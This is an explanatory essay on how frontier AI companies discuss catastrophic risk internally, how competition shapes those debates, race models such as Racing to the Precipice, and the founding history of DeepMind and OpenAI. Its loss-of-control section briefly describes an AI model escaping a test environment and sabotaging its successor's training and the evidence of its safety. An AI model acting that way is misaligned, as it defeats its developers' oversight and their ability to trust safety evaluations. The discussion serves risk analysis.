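# How frontier AI companies discuss catastrophic risk internally, and how competition shapes those discussions

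## What outsiders can know about these discussions

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day. People inside these companies have argued since the beginning about whether their work could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. Those arguments affect whether a company trains a more powerful model, how long it tests the model, whether it sells access to it, and whether it holds back when a competitor will not.

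Almost all of these discussions take place in private meetings and company chat channels. Outsiders learn about them from court exhibits, leaked messages, people who quit, and documents that the companies choose to publish or are required to publish.

### What the staff are afraid of

The feared outcomes fall into three families: misuse, loss of control, and an extreme concentration of power.

Misuse means that a person or group uses a model to do harm they could not otherwise have done. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the main worries. In its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic links dangerous abilities to the protections they call for and distinguishes two cases of biological or chemical attack. In one, a model gives significant help to somebody with roughly an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known type of weapon. In the other, a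 well-funded team uses the model in place of a scarce world-class specialist and produces a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI describes similar dangers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and gives biology priority over nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb-maker still needs fissile material and classified knowledge. The framework's most dangerous tier for cyberattacks includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help.

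Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The familiar example is a model that breaks out of a test environment. Anthropic also describes a less visible route, in which a company relies on its current model for much of its own research. The model could then influence how engineers train its successor and tamper with the evidence they use to judge whether the successor is safe. If nobody noticed this sabotage, it could raise the odds of a catastrophe much later. Some staff therefore worry about internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, as much as they worry about public release.

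In the remaining group of risks, the AI does what its operators want, but only a few people control it. Anthropic warns that systems able to do the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy and AI could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It recommends that companies with such systems restrict what their own insiders, including the chief executive, can do with them. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following them on its own. OpenAI's governance framework lists four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It does not list seizure of power by a company or government. The closest risk it covers is election interference, which it classes as manipulation.

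Risks from rogue AI and from human misuse overlap in practice, since the damage could look much the same. *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, in Digital Trends, relays an Axios report that industry leaders have been privately working through a scenario in which a cyberattack cuts off electricity, water or banking. They reportedly consider that either a rogue AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) or a malicious person using a public model could be responsible.

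### How large is a catastrophe?

California has put numbers on the term. Under the State of California's SB 53 (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

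- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Legislators excluded lawful federal government activity and harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. Concentration of power is also missing, and it mostly falls outside the definition because a group might use AI to entrench itself without ever causing a single incident with 50 casualties.

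OpenAI uses California's statutory thresholds in its governance framework, but notes that its older, separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic rejects any statutory definition for its own policy and reserves the phrase for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far below what Anthropic's policy describes. A company's claim that catastrophic risk is "low" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it is using. A broad definition is the most useful for following the internal debates, covering harms that range from mass death or vast economic damage to human extinction.

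### Who takes part in a decision

Safety researchers test a model for dangerous abilities and write up what they find. At OpenAI, their results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend approving a release, further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership may accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the result. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published that version of the framework in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI has since reorganised this work, dissolving the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and giving its duties to other groups, according to the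 OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor.

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees. However, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

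Large investors have no formal step in either procedure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects a majority of the board, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes. But investors supply the money for the next model, and the resulting pressure can be strong while leaving little written record. An organisation chart is a poor guide to that pressure because it shows only who may decide, not who argued for what or who gave way.

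### What each kind of evidence can show

Court exhibits are the most direct record outsiders have of these discussions. A court can compel a company to hand over emails and messages that their writers never expected strangers to read, and *Musk v. Altman* has produced such messages from OpenAI's early years. However, the opposing lawyers choose which messages to present, and these are often years old by then. Witnesses who testify under oath can be cross-examined and punished for lying, but they may have forgotten details or have a stake in the verdict.

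Leaked chats give a recent record of exact words from a known channel, but the leaker chooses which messages to share and a journalist chooses which of those to publish. Readers rarely see the replies or learn how many colleagues read a message without agreeing with it. Anonymous sources can describe meetings that left no written trace, but readers then depend on the reporter's judgement of who was in the room and what the sources wanted from the story.

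When former staff speak under their own names, others can check what job they held, when they held it and what they had access to. But they are a skewed sample, because researchers who resign in alarm have more reason to write about it than contented ones do. Contracts and confidentiality have also discouraged staff from speaking. In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the dangers. Anthropic now promises not to let any non-disparagement clause of its own stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Former employees without such a promise may be silent because of a contract, so outsiders can't infer their opinions from their silence.

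The companies write their own safety documents, which are detailed. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests and protections. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, because they assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for proceeding. Readers can learn from these documents what a company was prepared to defend in public, but much less about who disagreed. California forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. Under Anthropic's procedure, internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust, but the company doesn't have to publish it. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, while the public version may omit trade secrets or details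 that could help an attacker. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are significant, or when the trust asks for one.

Internal deployment is even harder to see from outside. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to the bill removed these assessments from public disclosure.

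Securities filings may overstate or understate a company's private concern about catastrophic risk. A company that sells shares must disclose its risks, and lawyers tend to list everything, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A warning about humanity's survival in such a list may therefore reflect legal caution more than private dread. Still, the lists vary in length. Anthropic's fills 93 pages, while that of SpaceX, a rival in AI, fills 38, according to an Associated Press comparison in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that wants buyers for its shares also has a motive to sound ordinary. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's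 willingness to pay for safety. Both readings can be right, since lawyers can insist on a warning and then word it weakly. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the accuracy of these filings.

### Grading a claim

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, described the reaction. Its reporters had viewed a company chat in which one Anthropic employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying." The report is strong evidence that an employee wrote this, but "all" is one person's impression of their colleagues and so is weak evidence of what the others had been saying.

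Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She cited more than two dozen sources, a large number for this kind of story, so the worry is unlikely to be limited to one or two disgruntled people. But she quotes no internal document, some of the people she spoke to about the debate work outside the companies, and the share of staff that "many" represents is unknown. Her report supports the claim that there was substantial worry, but not that most employees shared it.

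Some reports deserve more trust than a description of a mood but less than a written message. For example, two people who attended an OpenAI employee meeting told The New York Times that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. There is no transcript, but the account identifies the speaker and the occasion, many other attendees could contradict it, and Bloomberg had published an earlier report. The newspaper's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which the article discloses, is also relevant to judging the account.

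Leaks and resignations probably make the companies look more frightened than they are, because alarmed people are more likely to talk. Official documents probably make them look calmer and more united than they are. A claim is therefore better supported when both kinds of source agree on it than when two sources of the same kind do. If employees describe a delay and the company confirms it on the record, outsiders can be fairly confident that it happened, even if the motive is disputed.

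### Where the record is thin

No frontier AI company publishes minutes of the meetings where it decides to train or release a model. Even a good document usually records only the outcome, or one side of the argument on one day.

The record is also thinner for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI than for OpenAI and Anthropic. Litigation and departures have made private disagreements at OpenAI public, and Anthropic has published long policies, filed a prospectus and had its chats leaked. This difference is weak evidence of how worried each company's employees are. According to the report carried by The Straits Times, researchers at Google and Meta joined the conversations after Coxon's resignation, but the chat messages it quotes come from Anthropic, and Google DeepMind declined to comment. Google's and Meta's securities filings also have to cover many other businesses.

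The evidence here about Chinese developers comes from American companies and the reporters who cover them. Chinese start-ups appear in it as competitors whose models give American executives a reason to fear falling behind if they slow down. This helps explain how Americans argue about a pause, but it doesn't show whether engineers at a Chinese company such as DeepSeek discuss the same scenarios among themselves, or whether any of them has ever held back a model because of those scenarios.

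## Why a company that fears catastrophe may still race

Some of the people who believe that AI could kill millions have founded companies to build it, and many more have joined them. Their reasoning has changed little over the years. It runs in four steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part.
2. The world is safer with a careful developer at the front than with a careless one.
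3. A developer can only stay at the front by raising and earning large sums of money, which means releasing products.
4. A cautious company therefore has to compete.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk discussed a version of this argument in their 2015 emails, before OpenAI existed, and Anthropic has made it openly. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, its March 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic starts from the expectation that AI progress will be very rapid and its effects very large. In a later passage, reposted by the Hacker News user kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave it to others.

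### Somebody will build it anyway

Defenders of the first step point out that the basic recipe for a powerful model, large amounts of data and computing power, is widely known. If one company shut down, its rivals could hire its researchers and take over its customers, and Chinese developers would continue anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey doesn't show how many of these programmes could afford to build a frontier model, so it is better evidence that somebody will try to develop artificial general intelligence than that somebody will soon succeed.

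Even if powerful AI is bound to arrive, the danger depends partly on when. According to the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, developers need time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity. They need this time even if AI systems do most of the safety research.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies during a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down partially, and the industry gets only part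 of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of the real risk. The model suggests that "it would happen anyway" is too strong, because one company's restraint has some effect on the others, although a common rule has far more.

Each company expects its rivals to keep racing, and keeps racing itself. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Signatories of a July 2026 petition, including staff of OpenAI,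 Anthropic, Google and Meta, similarly wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

So the people who make the argument seem to believe that somebody will build powerful AI unless the main developers can agree not to. That belief gives a company a duty to work for an agreement as well as a reason to compete. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He said these were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible.

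### Better us than them

A careful developer improves the outcome only if it knows how to make a powerful system safe and keeps investing in safety when a rival is a month behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that developers willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence. If so, the careful company has to match some of their speed, and it may lose the caution that justified its existence.

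In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 strategy statement, Matuschak complains that the document barely discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees all face enormous pressure to accelerate, he writes, and a company that claims it will resist needs to explain how. Anthropic's answer relies partly on the voting powers of its trust and its founders. These powers protect the company from outside investors, but they do much less to protect it from its leaders' belief that they must stay ahead.

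People also disagree about who can be trusted to develop AI safely. The Hacker News commenter who reposted Anthropic's passage mocked the company's defence work and thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology. Someone who fears concentration of power most may see a careful company with a large lead as part of the problem.

Another objection is that a new company seldom replaces a careless one. It usually joins the race as an additional competitor, and the others speed up in response. One reader commenting on a copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that claimed to care most about safety, were accelerating progress by racing each other. The essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* goes further and argues that these researchers sped up AI development from the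 start and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. The essay acknowledges that its case is one-sided.

The usual reply is that nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never been founded. Its researchers would probably have kept working somewhere, perhaps at OpenAI, and other people would have found many of the same techniques a little later. That is a fair point, but it also means outsiders can't tell how much safer a careful company makes its rivals, any more than they can tell how much it speeds them up.

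### The price of a place at the front

A safety-minded company needs to be near the front partly for research, because some dangerous behaviour may only appear in the most capable models. Being near the front also gives it influence, since governments and rivals listen to companies with leading products.

Neither reason requires a company to be first. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be close enough to the front for its research to be relevant, but not at the front, to avoid feeding the race. The commenter added that Claude, Anthropic's model, seemed to be ahead of anything public when it came out. This is second-hand evidence of what one employee believed, so it can't establish company policy. Whether or not it was policy, the strategy would be hard to follow, because a company that wants to stay near the front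 has to accelerate whenever the leader does.

Earning revenue also takes computing power away from safety work. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safe, and each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. Sales pay for the next data centre, which could later run safety research, so revenue can still support safety. But this only justifies selling enough to fund the safety work, and it doesn't establish how much that is.

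### The race to the top

Anthropic answers the charge that it only adds to the competition by saying it hopes for a "race to the top". In such a race, a leading company sets higher standards and its rivals have to match them to keep their customers, staff and reputation. Dubach, a commentator who worked through a dozen of Amodei's interviews, thinks Anthropic's founding argument depends on this claim about competing on safety.

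Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that markets reward safe products when buyers can tell which ones are safe and are themselves harmed if they choose badly. A bank that buys an AI system can notice wrong answers, but it can't easily tell whether the system would help someone else make a pathogen, and most of the pathogen's victims would never have bought the system. A catastrophe may also cost more than any company could pay, which makes the threat of a lawsuit a much weaker deterrent. The market is therefore likely to push companies towards making reliable, well-behaved products much more than towards preventing mass death.

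The essay on moderate accelerationists judges the race to the top by whether Anthropic's early researchers set an example worth following, and firmly concludes that they did not. A narrower test would be what rivals have copied. Publishing a policy costs them little, so only delaying a profitable model would show that a leader can pull rivals towards standards that cost them money.

### Marginal risk

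A company that has decided to compete must still decide whether to release each model. Staff often consider the marginal risk, meaning the risk their own company would add given what others are doing. If rivals already sell an equally dangerous model, withholding another may not protect anyone.

Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Once the first company releases its model, the second adds little danger by releasing its own. But the first may have released its model because it expected the second to do so within weeks. Each company could then reasonably argue that its own release added little danger, even though together they created a danger that neither would have created alone.

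The argument is sound for an ability that rivals already offer in comparable form, with safeguards no better than one's own. It is weak for a new ability, and weaker still when rivals said to offer it "already" are only expected to offer it soon. It also tends to leave out how a release affects rivals' speed. In Gan's model, companies make a related error. Each of three racing companies counts only about a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. Several companies have nevertheless written versions of the argument into their safety frameworks as competitor clauses.

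### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about racing into a short mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, its skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
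- *µ* shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is high, a team gains little by being reckless.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or hostility. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, where *s* is its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

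Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader has an advantage of *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by dropping just below *s* − *d*. The follower would then win, and its project would succeed with a probability of about *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower therefore gains by undercutting when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The highest safety level at which it gains nothing by undercutting is *d*/*e*, capped at 1. This matches the paper's formula, which writes the advantage as Δ.

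With an advantage of 0.2, the results are:

| Hostility (*e*) | Leader's safety level (*d*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row and would choose complete safety if it had no rival. Yet in the first row, competition from the follower leads it to accept an 80% chance of disaster.

In general the gap between the teams is also a matter of luck, so the paper averages over every possible set of capabilities. It does this for three cases: teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Setting *µ* to 1 in its formulas gives these chances of disaster:

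| Teams | Hostility | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger throughout this table, which supports the complaint about careful entrants. But extra teams can reduce the risk in a case outside the table, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win. In the model, less hostility between teams never increases the risk.

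The paper's surprising result is that complete ignorance is the safest case, because a team that can't tell how close its rivals are has less reason to reduce its precautions. The paper also cautions that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model also points to a problem with the "better us than them" argument. People who believe that a rival would misuse powerful AI have a high *e*, and the model predicts that they will take greater risks to stop that rival from winning. Those risks may make everyone less safe, even if the distrust is justified.

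### What later work changes

Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took care, but each is tempted to cut corners. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and all suffer if nobody cooperates. Staff at frontier AI companies who fear extinction think the last condition is plainly met. But the companies have little trust in one another, and one that paused alone could quickly lose customers and researchers. Cooperation means keeping to an agreed level of care, and the companies could still compete on everything else.

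They also ask why drug companies, which also care about speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have made failures expensive enough to keep every company above a minimum standard of safety.

A small gap between teams increases the danger in the 2013 model, but later theory is less clear. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits unless it catches up, but a capable and very hostile one takes the risk while it is behind, so the shared danger falls once it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this second laggard to a runner who is just far enough behind that cheating is the only way to win. They also find that making a technology somewhat safer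 can increase the total risk, because it encourages the players to deploy more dangerous versions. By analogy, an AI company could respond to a safety breakthrough by moving faster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little experimental support for the point about laggards. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid better. The researchers set the maximum risk from unsafe choices at 10%, 60% or 90%. They concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all drove unsafe choices, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. But players bore only their own risk, so the experiment doesn't capture the fact that an AI catastrophe would also kill the reckless player's rival.

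In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, companies can watch each other and respond, which the teams in the 2013 model can't do. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep developing until they choose to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes them only up to a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, there can be an equilibrium in which neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Firms that think their rival is probably the kind that never stops will race to disaster in every equilibrium.

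*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. At low risk the firms race, and at high risk pacing is the only equilibrium. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. For example, if safety advances at half the top speed of development and racing side by side would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, the paper's formula implies that two equally advanced firms do better by pacing together once the effective hazard exceeds 5% a year. Each may still be tempted to break away, especially if it can hide a new model inside the company for a while.

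This is compatible with the 2013 finding that knowledge is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that a rival is close behind can tempt a team to cut corners, while knowing that a rival has stopped can make it safe to stop too. Proposals for companies to share measurements from their training runs depend on the second effect being larger. But *Racing to Ruin* finds that at middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

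### Is it really a race?

AI development may not be a race with a finishing line. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint speculative and suggest that companies may instead be competing indefinitely to stay ahead. They add that being first is often overrated, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that is true of AI, a company that delays by a few months would lose some sales but could still compete. The best argument for a finishing line is recursive self-improvement, because a company whose models build better models could gain a permanent lead. Executives who expect that have a much stronger motive to hurry than those who expect ordinary competition.

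The situation may also not be a prisoner's dilemma, as it is usually called. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting even when the other cooperates, but Hassabis and Amodei described a preference for stopping if everyone else stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, the situation firms face depends on the level of risk. A firm carries on whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profits, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops, and the firms lack assurance that the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly describes governments as facing a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes governments' continued racing to the belief that a country becomes more secure by pressing ahead without safety measures.

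Real companies differ from all these models in important ways. The 2013 model has a single winner, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In practice, several companies sell AI systems of similar strength at the same time, and the least careful of them could cause the disaster. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. And it assumes that any developer can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, which none has demonstrated. In Gan's model, delay can even increase the danger, because the world spends longer with a hazardous system before anyone learns to control it.

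Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that a company knows its chance of disaster, which the teams in Armstrong's model can calculate exactly. Inside a real company, a safety researcher may put the risk of the next model at 20% while a product manager puts it near zero, and no test can yet show who is right. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, a company that accepts the researcher's estimate should look for rivals willing to stop with it, while one that accepts the product manager's should continue whatever its rivals do.

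## Founding the laboratories out of fear of rivals, 2014–2021

### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. They thought success could be dangerous, and they needed far more money than they had. In January 2014 they sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million, on the unusual conditions that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that Google set up an ethics and safety board. Suleyman pressed Google for the board harder than DeepMind's other leaders did, according to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis.

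Google never published the names of the board's members. Elon Musk, an outside member who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted a board meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, in August 2015. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, he came away convinced that Google had no intention of letting the board restrain it. No second meeting is publicly known. In December 2015, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind that he was helping to fund.

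DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal status, similar to that of a non-profit, because they thought no single company should control the kind of AI they hoped to build. According to Parmy Olson's reporting in The Wall Street Journal, they told staff in the spring of 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of their work. Neither company has published the contract from the 2014 sale, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke a binding term or let a vague promise lapse. Either way, the founders had lost most of their bargaining power once they could no longer walk away from the sale and relied on Google to pay for their staff and chips.

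### "Someone other than Google"

At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI essentially came out of a conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page had called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, while The New York Times placed it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If the later date is right, the quarrel can't have been the origin of OpenAI, because Musk had already agreed to Sam Altman's plan for a new laboratory.

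Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had raised the idea with Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the released correspondence.

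Altman also promised to support regulation, and the two men were preparing a public letter on the subject. But in June Altman advised holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way, which meant they would start competing before they asked for rules.

The founders planned controls on dangerous technology before they had built any. In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. By October, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he was suggesting a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first two members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he planned to require in the bylaws that the board consent to the release of any technology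 that might compromise humanity's safety, and to mention this in researchers' contracts. All these plans had the same weakness, because Altman and Musk were also raising the money and worrying about Google, so the board would have felt the competitive pressure it was meant to resist.

### Openness, safety and recruitment

Musk's fear about DeepMind was largely that one company would control the resulting AI. He wanted to call the new laboratory "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, argued in March 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, which made giving away research look like a safety measure.

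Hassabis disagreed. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, explained that the worry was a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming capability. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind first.

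Sutskever largely accepted this. He wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Within a month of announcing OpenAI, its founders privately expected to abandon the openness its name suggested, and they were keeping it partly to help them hire. They did not hide this completely. Brockman drafted an answer for Wired magazine saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

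Recruitment was an urgent problem. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

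That month Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years would probably pass 10%. He gave no calculation, and said he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule is sensible for an ordinary business, but if every developer in a dangerous race follows it, each will believe its rivals are closer to success than they are and hurry for no reason. By December he was telling associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because its "sense of urgency is not as high".

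### The bill for hardware

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they couldn't keep up with rivals on donations alone. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a reply to Musk's lawsuit, includes the relevant emails. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that engineers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in one large experiment. Before that, he wrote, an academic laboratory could compete with Google, because Google's advantage was in running many experiments at once. Now the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger.

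In a July email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million, and thought that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. The email lists four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results every year, more GPUs, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Safety research isn't on the list. Sutskever may have taken that work for granted, but the omission fits a belief that whoever leads will get to decide how safe the technology is. He wrote that with enough funding they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

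China became another reason to change course. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project, though he gave no date for that last step.

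### Fear of an AGI dictatorship

The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, told him in August that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

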